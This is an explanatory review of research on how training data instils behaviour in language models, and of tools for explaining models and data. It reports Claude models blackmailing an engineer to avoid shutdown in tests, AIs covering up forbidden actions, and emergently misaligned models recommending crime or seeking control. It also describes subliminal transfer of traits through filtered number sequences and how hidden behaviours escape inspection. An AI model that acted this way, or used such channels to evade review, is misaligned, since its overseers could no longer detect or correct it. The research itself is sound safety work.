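Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did those trained on insecure code explicitly requested for educational purposes. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), describes the educational examples as the original ones with only the requests changed. So the same flawed code produced misaligned models with one set of requests but not with the other, and someone who checked only the code could not have told the two datasets apart.

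In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that the effect is not specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

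All the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. The subtly wrong answers, which a reader would be more likely to miss, did slightly more damage than the obvious ones. The effect also depended on other parts of the training:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Bad examples mixed with good ones | Misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice, but took 75% insecure code |
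| No earlier safety training | About as much misalignment |
| Rewards for wrong answers instead of examples to copy | Misalignment in many of the fields tested |
| Insecure code, then about 120 examples of secure code | Misalignment fell to 0.1% |
| Insecure code, then a similar amount of correct health advice | Misalignment fell to 0.5% |

The fourth row shows that a dataset's proportions can be a poor guide to how the trained model behaves. About 98% of the examples in that run were insecure, yet the model ended up almost free of misalignment because the good examples came last.

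Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out why bad advice has such broad effects. It breaks a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text, into features that people can often label. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Then they added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused bad behaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better.

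Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in its original training, or pre-training, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens the characters that make such advice more likely, so the model also behaves more like them in other ways. If this is right, the 6,000 examples are only part of the cause, and the rest is in the pre-training text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions research that traced features of this kind back to pre-training documents.

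Researchers still disagree about what causes the misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each rival explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody can test them against each other. The form of misalignment also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate people's privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations.

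### Owls in number sequences

A reader of the insecure code could at least see that something was wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues created datasets in which people could not find anything wrong. They studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Their main experiment went like this:

1. **Create a teacher.** They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time.
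2. **Generate data.** The teacher continued lists of numbers 30,000 times.
3. **Filter the data.** They removed every answer that broke the required format, which left only digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. **Train a student.** They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these examples.
5. **Test it.** They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

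The share of answers that named owls rose from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher with no special instructions, or from teachers that preferred other animals, did not have this effect. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

Misalignment spread in the same way. This time the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of the secure-code and educational teachers. The rate was about 8% when the student was trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead. The researchers had first discarded 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, removing every one that had a wrong answer or that another model flagged as suspicious.

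Subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to start from the same model or a very similar one. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass on a preference to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did influence each other. The effect disappeared when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Even between copies of the same model, some preferences did not transfer, for unknown reasons.

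A toy model illustrates the condition. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is *a*, and it outputs the number *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *a* to 0.1, so it outputs 0.1. A student that learns to output 0.1 by gradient descent will raise both parameters equally, to 0.05. It now likes owls half as much as the teacher does, although its only training example was a number. If the student were instead a model that outputs *b* − *a*, the same example would lower its *a* to −0.05, and it would like owls less than before.

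Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in parameters, and let *J* be the matrix of slopes that relates changes in the parameters to changes in the output for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about *J*Δ. If the student reduces the squared difference with one small step of size α, its parameters change by α*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

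Δ · α*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = α‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at a right angle to it. The theorem covers only a single small step, so it does not guarantee that a preference will last through a whole training run.

The numbers may contain subtle references to owls that everybody missed. Cloud and colleagues think this is unlikely, because inspection by people and by a language model found none, and because a reference with an ordinary meaning should also influence other companies' models. I find the second reason more convincing, since failing to find a reference is weak evidence when the question is whether readers can see it.

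These experiments are strong evidence against relying on reading the data, but weaker evidence against explaining where the data came from. Anyone planning to train another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers would have a warning if a record stated that a misaligned copy wrote them. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking the origins of data and models. As with asthma and intensive care, the missing fact is about how the data was produced. But somebody would first have to discover that the teacher was misaligned, which requires examining that model.

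Subliminal learning may also explain some cases of emergent misalignment, because models wrote much of the bad data. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers that GPT-4o had written. But subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Misalignment also appeared in their experiments with rewards, where the model received only scores for its own answers and had no teacher's text to imitate.

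### Good examples that taught little

Training data can also look good but fail to teach what developers intended. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude models, which in fictional tests sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar situations, and the AI behaved well in every one. The rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

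They then generated new answers in which the AI also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. But training on situations close to the tests did not help with the other kinds of misbehaviour that an automated auditor looked for. This is worse than if the training had simply failed, because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains.

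A less similar dataset worked better. In "difficult advice", the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the test result of the 85 million, and the model also did better on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

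In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also lowered the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%. Few of these texts resembled the tests, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Someone who checked whether the AI behaved well in each example would have approved both the first dataset and the better ones. With hindsight, a careful reader might have noticed that the first contained less moral reasoning. But I doubt anyone could have predicted the difference between 15% and 3% from reading the datasets, or guessed that training on examples of advice to users would prevent blackmail.

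Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the original cause. They concluded that it was mostly a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of an AI using tools to act by itself. They think the model fell back in unfamiliar situations on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The explanation is useful and is about data, but searching the safety data for harmful examples would not have found it. This supports the people in the study by Nguyen and colleagues who wanted to know what data were missing.

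The evidence comes from one company's models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why the successful methods work and that their tests could miss dangerous behaviour.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

All of these are still effects of data, so someone who favors explaining the data can reply that the problem is how the data is read. On this view, it's more useful to ask how a dataset will change a particular model than what a person would conclude from reading it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this reply in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where they argue that emergent misalignment is predictable from the training data when the data is viewed through the model's own activations.

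They first ran the training prompts through the original model and averaged the activations to get a centre, *c*. For a test prompt with activations *h*, the distance from the training data is

*d* = 1 − cos(*h*, *c*)

where cos is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. After fine-tuning the model on harmful data, they had another model rate how evil its answers were to 822 test prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data drew worse answers. For models without the harmful training it was only −0.07.

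This result is impressive, although Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network, and both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger. A bigger limitation is that the distance depends only on the prompts, so a dataset with the same questions but correct answers would have the same distances. The method can therefore predict where harmful training will do the most damage, but not whether a dataset is harmful.

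Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. So even a complete and accurate list of the facts and errors in a dataset would leave out its format, which can affect the model's behavior.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the models switch to an evil persona. When they instructed a model to act out a persona, its bad behaviour did not depend on distance from any training data. This result counts against a complete switch, but less so against the account of Wang and colleagues, who describe several features that fine-tuning strengthens to different degrees. The two groups' findings do conflict on how general such internal patterns are. When Li and colleagues took a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained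 on bad medical advice, the second model became *more* misaligned.

Persona vectors are a related tool. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others instructed a model to be evil, then to be kind, and recorded its activations each time. The persona vector is the difference:

*v* = average activations when evil − average activations when kind

Li and colleagues describe the work as showing that narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's persona broadly, which could account for emergent misalignment. In principle, a developer could also screen training texts by measuring how far they push a model's activations along *v*. But the developer would have to choose the trait in advance, and a vector for evil would not detect a preference for owls. The number sequences also had no effect when a model only read them, so a method that measures activations only during reading might miss subliminal learning altogether.

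Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search for many traits at once. In one test, Wang and colleagues used only the training datasets, not their 44 questions, to find which features had become more active. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were among the top 100. Anyone reading those features' labels would have had some warning that the model was learning more than bad car repair from the data.

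The toxic persona feature also rose clearly when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. This seems promising, but a developer could also see the rise as a false alarm, since these models never became misaligned on the tests. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for and had a copy of the model from just before a short fine-tuning run.

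Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to go further and control what a model learns from each example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "intentional design" and illustrates it with a text in which a model does mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach it both. To separate the lessons, Goodfire computes a score for each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

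score of feature *i* = average over tokens of *a*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *g*)

Here *a*ᵢ is how active the feature is, *d*ᵢ is its direction in the network, and *g* is the gradient, which contains the change that training on this text would make. TracIn compares the gradients of two examples in a similar way, but these scores link an example to labelled concepts. The text affected features for pirate talk, but also features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which few readers would have said the text teaches.

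A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire writes that other algorithms can succeed, and that a related method reduced a language model's false statements and kept working over billions of tokens of training. But the essay is mainly a statement of aims by a company with a stake in the idea, and it gives few measurements. Goodfire calls the pirate analysis "somewhat hacky". It also says that current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours and that a feature's meaning may change during training.

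Using interpretability to train a model could also spoil interpretability as a check on that model, much as training on test questions spoils a test. Goodfire proposes using one set of tools for training and another for checking. This might work, but only if the two sets miss different problems.

If these tools become reliable, they will strengthen the case for explaining data as well as models. They can't support explaining data instead of models, because they all examine a model to find out what it will learn from the data.

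### When the inside is hard to read

Researchers often test tools for looking inside a model on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some odd behaviour, so that they know what the tools should find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual training methods make these behaviours unrealistically easy to find, which would make the tools seem more effective than they are.

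The researchers trained 61 models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed a given quirk about equally often. They then trained another 96 models to imitate the first ones, always starting from a different base model than the imitated model's, to rule out subliminal learning.

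One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It led to a correct identification of the quirk 41.1% of the time for the original models, but only 16.3% for the imitators. For imitators of models that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the figure was 5.6%.

When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the submarine data with synthetic data, the new models mentioned submarines about as often as the old ones, but the quirk was harder to find inside them. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference in the one case they tested. Mixing in unrelated data made models harder to read in some cases and easier in others.

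A failed search inside a model is therefore weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour. These results also make Wang and colleagues' success seem less general, since the models they studied had just undergone a short, narrow fine-tuning. In the submarine and cake experiments, sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. Their other tools usually worked best when an earlier version of the model was available for comparison, which is not always the case.

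The quirk would probably have been easier to find here with access to the training data, because many of the examples stated or displayed it. But with the number sequences, asking the student about its favourite animal revealed what reading its data could not. The models in the lottery experiments had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models with dangerous behaviours.

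### Where mechanistic interpretability stands

The people who build these tools have become more modest about what they can explain. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and toward work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

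According to Lindsey, developers can currently catch some problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, but newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. AI systems have also been involved in cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, among other incidents, and investigators want to know what led to them. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

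The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model, which is close to what Biderman and colleagues asked for. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The first attempt to stop the blackmail fits this description.

Some recent work suggests that investigators can find the source of a problem without seeing the data. Anthropic had earlier given four teams a model with a hidden goal, which was to please the reward models that score an AI's answers during training. The teams also received a representative sample of the model's training data, and were asked to explain the cause of one of its behaviours. Anthropic later gave automated investigators a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in plain words. Investigators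 with this tool found the root cause more effectively than those using other methods, and could succeed without access to the data that had caused the problem. But this was a model organism, meaning that its makers had trained the goal into it on purpose. A goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might be much harder to find.

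## Explaining outputs, internal concepts and training data together

Someone investigating a strange output rarely knows in advance whether the cause is in the input, the model's internal workings or the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that studying only one of these is not enough. For example, a list of important input features may not show that a model relies on sensitive information, while a search of its neurons finds a group that encodes a biased pattern.

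### One scoring problem

Three research communities have mostly worked separately. One scores input features, another scores training examples, and a third scores model components such as neurons and layers. Zhang and colleagues treat these as three versions of one problem. Each time, researchers start from an output and want a number for everything that might have contributed to it, and they calculate the numbers in similar ways:

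| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one thing | Covering part of an image | Retraining without an example | Causal tracing |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Add up slopes along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

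Causal tracing runs a model three times. Suppose a language model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 on the first run, and adding noise to the input lowers this to 0.1 on the second. On the third run, researchers keep the noise but reset one layer's activations to their values from the first run. If the probability rises to 0.5, resetting that layer alone has recovered half of the lost probability.

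The comparison shows where methods are missing. For example, some methods for features and for training examples use second derivatives, but Zhang and colleagues found none for components that do. The three fields also share problems, including heavy computation and scores that change with the random seed, so a solution in one may help the others.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that these fields have done well separately. A method for scoring training examples competes with other ways of choosing data, and a method for scoring neurons competes with other ways of shrinking a network, so researchers may learn more by comparing each method with its direct competitors. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within a field, but think this is no reason to ignore ideas from the others.

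A bigger difficulty is that similar formulas do not give equally good evidence. Scores for training data are much harder to check than the other two kinds, because removing an example means training a new model. All three kinds also cover only what the developer already has, so none could reveal a fact missing from the records, such as the intensive care in the pneumonia case.

### Splitting one prediction three ways

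Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, went further and calculated several kinds of score together. Their method splits a prediction by training example, parameter and training step:

final output = output before training + Σ contribution of each example, through each parameter, at each step + effect of weight decay

Suppose a bank's model scores risk as *a* × debt + *b*, and both parameters start at 0. It takes one training step on Ann, who had a debt of 1 and failed to repay, and then one on Ben, who had a debt of 2 and also failed to repay. The target score for both is 1. With a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.1, Ann's step raises both parameters to 0.1. Ben's step then adds 0.14 to *a* and 0.07 to *b*. A new applicant with a debt of 3 gets a score of 0.24 × 3 + 0.17 = 0.89, which splits up like this:

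| | Through *a* | Through *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.89 |

In a deep network, the slope that links a parameter to the output changes during each training step, so Eichin and colleagues average it over points along the step. With 100 points, the sums reproduced every classification by three small networks. With 10 points, the sums for one network matched 75% of its answers. The mathematics also covers AdamW, a standard training algorithm that carries over part of each update to later steps.

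Scores that add up exactly may still not measure each training record's causal effect. If the bank had left out Ann, the model would have made a larger error on Ben and taken a bigger step, and the new applicant would have scored 0.70. Ann's record therefore raised the score by only 0.19, less than half of the 0.40 in the table. Eichin and colleagues do not present their scores as causal explanations. When they tested how well the scores predicted the effect of leaving out training data, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well.

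The method seems more useful for finding out when different parts of a network learn. Eichin and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. By about step 800 it had memorised the training examples but failed on nearly all new ones, and by step 1,939 it got every new one right. The scores suggested that the middle layers had learned a good way to represent the numbers, and that the outer layers then adapted to it. To test this, the researchers copied two middle layers into an otherwise random network. It learned to handle new examples within 200 steps, without memorising first. This experiment is stronger evidence than the scores, but the researchers used the scores to choose which layers to copy.

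Storing every contribution quickly becomes impossible. A network with a million parameters, 50,000 training examples, 1,000 steps and 10 outputs would need 500 trillion numbers. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues used 37 saved checkpoints and a newly sampled batch of text with the same mix of sources as the original batches. They added up the contributions of all the text in the batch. The result shows that learning shifted towards the attention layers after about 60,000 steps, but not which documents mattered. ExPLAIND also leaves out input features, so a loan applicant could not use it to find out which of her details affected the decision.

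### From a prediction to a preparation step

Training records have a history too, because developers usually clean and convert data before using them. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, propose to follow an explanation back through this history. They combine training data attribution with provenance, the record of the data's origins and changes. In their notation, *I*(*y*) is the set of training records that most influenced an output *y*, and the explanation is the provenance of each record in that set:

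explanation of *y* = {prov(*d*) : *d* in *I*(*y*)}

They demonstrate the idea on a passenger list from the Titanic, with a small neural network that predicts who survived:

1. **Prepare the data.** A script deletes the columns for name, ticket and cabin, fills in missing ages with the median age, and turns categories such as sex into columns of zeros and ones. A program called PROLIT watches the script run and records every change.
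2. **Make a prediction.** The researchers pick passenger 436, a 14-year-old girl in first class.
3. **Find influential records.** TracIn ranks passenger 234, a girl in third class, as the most influential training record for this prediction.
4. **Look up the record's history.** PROLIT shows two changes to it. The script converted the girl's sex into numbers, and before that it filled in her age, which was missing from the original list.

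Feature attribution could have shown that age mattered to the prediction, but not that the age in an influential record was a guess. If the script gives a small child the age of a typical adult, the model learns something false about how often adults survived. A developer who sees this can change one line of the script and retrain the model.

Missier and colleagues did not take that last step, so nobody knows whether the guessed age affected the prediction for passenger 436. They also do not explain why TracIn ranked these records so highly. Their diagram gives the filled-in age as 5, which would mean that about half the passengers were 5 or younger, so it must contain a mistake. People still need to check that provenance records make sense, though the mistake does not undermine the proposal.

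The chain also leaves out information at both ends. It starts from records that the model trained on, so an explanation would never include a passenger whom the script had deleted. It ends at the original file, so PROLIT can show that an age was missing but not why. The proposal therefore adds to data-centric explanations, which can include what people remember about how the data was collected, but does not replace them.

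### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

ExPLAIND and the Titanic example both explain ordinary networks. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs think explanation shouldn't start with ordinary networks, because nothing in ordinary training favors parts that people can name. They point out that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds find different features. They made concepts part of the training for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

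To build a list of concepts, the researchers first had another language model tag 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags, removed incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left over 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus with them.

Since software chose the names, Madsen and colleagues checked whether people could understand them. They showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. In a blind test of 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words, giving the library's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The library's names are therefore about as good as human ones, but a fair number of the concepts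 are unclear.

The concept layer sits between the main network and the last step, which gives every possible word a score. It splits the network's internal state into three parts:

state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept comes from the library and has its own direction in the network. The roughly 100,000 unknown concepts are directions that the model learned without labels. The remainder is whatever the concepts do not capture. After the second stage of training, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can contribute at each position in a text.

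Because the last step is linear, the score for a word is exactly the sum of these contributions. Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 6, with 3 from the concept of football, 2 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder. A user can see that football contributed most, and a developer can weaken that concept and calculate the direct effect on the score.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the contributions in the base model. That figure includes unknown concepts, so it is less impressive than it sounds. For "goal", the same measure would give 5 out of 6, or 83%, although only half of the score comes from a concept with a name in the library. A name can also be incomplete. If the direction for sports also carries information about gender, its contribution to the score is still correct, but a user would misunderstand it.

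The exact sum covers only the last step. It does not explain how the main network decided that a text was about football, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to explain every neuron or attention head. People can read the final sum, as they can in the additive pneumonia model, but that model added up a patient's recorded details, while Steerling adds up the outputs of a large network that nobody can read.

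Steerling's training also helps with explanations of the input. Methods that delete words often give a model text unlike anything it was trained on, so the change in its output may mean little. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden words, so text with a hidden word is normal input for it. To score a word, Integrated Gradients moves gradually from the hidden version to the real one and adds up the slopes of the model's output along the way. The points in between are still unusual input, because Steerling never trained on a blend of a hidden word and a real one.

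Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect what the model writes by adding a concept's direction to its internal state. At first this often damaged the text, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction. After some extra training, the combined score for topic and quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that training. The directions therefore influence the text, but the results do not show that they control it better than prompting does.

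### What the concept layer costs

Steerling was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. According to Madsen and colleagues, it performs on average within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. On seven benchmarks, the base model averages 51.6%, and the six models it is compared with average 57.8%. The best of them, OLMo 2, reaches 67.3%.

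The instruction-following version does worse, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks compared with 45.4% for five similar models, a relative gap of about 26%. Most people use instruction-following models, so the 10% figure may understate the loss in performance for them.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data, training method and amount of computing power used. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained many smaller models with and without the layer. Adding it slightly changed how performance improved with computing power, and they found no sign that the performance penalty grows with model size. At 8 billion parameters, the layer makes up only about 4% of the model. These results are good evidence that the approach keeps working as models grow, at least up to 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

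### Similar text or influential text?

Steerling can also show training passages alongside an output. This works by search:

1. While labelling the corpus, the annotation model turned each of about 11 billion passages into a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers stored these in a compressed index.
2. When Steerling writes a passage, the system averages its internal state over the words.
3. A small network translates this average into the annotation model's format.
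4. The system returns the stored passages whose numbers point in the most similar direction.

The system therefore retrieves similar text and does not measure causal influence. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the method a "scalable proxy for influence". But they write in the introduction that the model "traces its prediction" to training data, and readers who stop there could easily think it measures causal influence.

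Even as a measure of similarity, the search doesn't meet the paper's own standard, which is that results reflect what the model treats as similar if the same encoder handles both the prediction and the search. In the finished system, another model built the index, and the small network has to translate between the two. The only accuracy figure reported for the search, 96.8%, is the share of test passages for which the compressed index returned the passage itself among the top ten results. This shows that the index works, but not that the retrieved passages affected any output.

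The difference matters in practice. In Park and colleagues' retraining experiments, removing similar texts did much less damage than removing the texts TRAK had picked. A developer who used Steerling's search to find the source of a false claim might delete ten similar passages, retrain the model and still get the same claim.

Retraining would show whether the passages that Steerling's search returns influenced its outputs. Researchers could take a set of outputs, remove the passages returned for each from the training data, and train new models with several random seeds. For comparison, they would also need to train models without an equal number of random passages, and others without the passages that a simple keyword search finds. If the original outputs became much less likely only after removing the passages from Steerling's search, the search would be finding text that influenced them.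 Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so it would make sense to start with the small models from the scaling experiments, or with the data used to teach the model to follow instructions.

Researchers could also run a check that needs no retraining, by adding passages to the index that Steerling was not trained on. If the search ranked them as highly as real training text on the same subject, the ranking would not be evidence of what the model learned from. If it ranked the training text higher, that still would not prove the text had influenced the model.

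Of Steerling's three explanations, the one about training data is the least connected to the computation. A concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces the output, whereas deleting the training data index would not change the output.

### EXMOS: two kinds of explanation and both together

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better with several kinds of explanation, which none of the work above did. The participants were nurses, paramedics, health care assistants and trainees who had experience with diabetes patients. They used a model that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 Pima women. The model was right 80% of the time on test data, and the records had obvious faults, including many zeros for measurements that were unlikely to be zero.

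The researchers built three dashboards:

- The **model-centric** one listed the most important features, according to SHAP, and simple rules that roughly described the model's decisions.
- The **data-centric** one showed how the values of each feature were distributed, pointed out extreme or unbalanced values, and rated the quality of the data.
- The **combined** one contained all of this.

In the quantitative study, 70 people had 15 minutes to make the model more accurate by changing its training data. They could drop features or exclude patients by hand, or have the system automatically correct problems such as outliers. After each change, the system retrained the model and updated the explanations.

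The combined dashboard worked best. With it, 16 of the 18 participants (89%) improved the model, and their final accuracy was significantly higher than that of either other group. The paper puts the share who improved the model at 59.25% for the data-centric dashboard and 40% for the model-centric one. People with the combined dashboard also made fewer fruitless attempts:

| Dashboard | Manual changes that raised accuracy | Automatic corrections that raised accuracy |
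|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | 46% | 34% |
| Data-centric | 64% | 43% |
| Combined | 75% | 59% |

The difference in final accuracy between the data-centric and model-centric groups was not significant (*p* = 0.102). The reported shares also don't match the group sizes. The paper lists 25 people in the data-centric group and 27 in the model-centric group, but 59.25% is 16 out of 27 and 40% is 10 out of 25, so either the group sizes or the shares seem to have been swapped. The study therefore gives only weak support to explaining the data first. The advantage of the combined dashboard does support explaining the data alongside the model.

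Some of that advantage may have other causes. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questions. If the groups were about equal at the start, the combined dashboard lost the most people, perhaps because it was harder to use. Those who finished with it may therefore have been more capable. Participants could also try as many changes as they liked and keep the best result, so part of the improvement may have been due to chance, because the set of test patients was small.

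The groups did not differ significantly in how much people trusted the system, how well they thought they understood it, or how well they answered questions about it. People found the combined dashboard significantly more work to use. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the extra effort did not harm trust or understanding, but the groups may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. There was also no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether any of the three dashboards helped.

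The researchers interviewed 30 other people for the qualitative study, ten for each dashboard. Data-centric explanations did better in these interviews. Fourteen people said or implied that these explanations helped them understand how the system had changed after they altered the data. Sixteen found the model-centric explanations insufficient by themselves or hard to act on. One participant saw the accuracy go up and the explanations change, but could not tell why. Another already knew that glucose matters most in diabetes, so a chart that ranked it first was little help. These are opinions from short interviews, and the larger study did not find the same difference in measured understanding.

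Thirteen interviewees thought details about faults in the data were important for medical researchers but less relevant to ordinary health workers. That fits the first study, where participants were in effect acting as developers. A nurse deciding whether to trust one prediction cannot drop a feature and retrain the model. Eleven interviewees also wanted explanations for individual patients.

Seven participants said they would trust the system more if it were open about how the data were collected. The data-centric dashboard could show that the records contained suspicious zeros, and one participant guessed that the system, rather than the patients, had caused them. To check this guess, she would have needed to know what the people who filled in the records did when they had no measurement.

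## Who can see the training data

The health workers who tested EXMOS could at least look at the records behind the diabetes model. People who use a leading chatbot usually have nothing comparable, because its developer keeps most of the training data secret. So even if the data were the best place to look for an explanation, only people with access could start there. What everyone else can do depends on what the developer releases:

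| What outsiders have | Test how inputs change outputs | Study the internal workings | Trace outputs to training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Yes | No | No |
| The model's parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| The parameters and the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power |

Some laws now require companies to explain their decisions to the people affected, and others require developers to publish information about their training data.

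### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Lawyers had long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and on 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, which assesses people's credit, had automatically rated her not creditworthy. The company later told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to reveal more because it considered its method a trade secret.

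A court in Vienna asked an expert what a woman needed to know about the score a company had given her. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check whether the company was telling the truth.

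The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman in the case how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

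The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The woman had good reason to doubt her first explanation, since it described someone with excellent credit. A false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder for her to detect.

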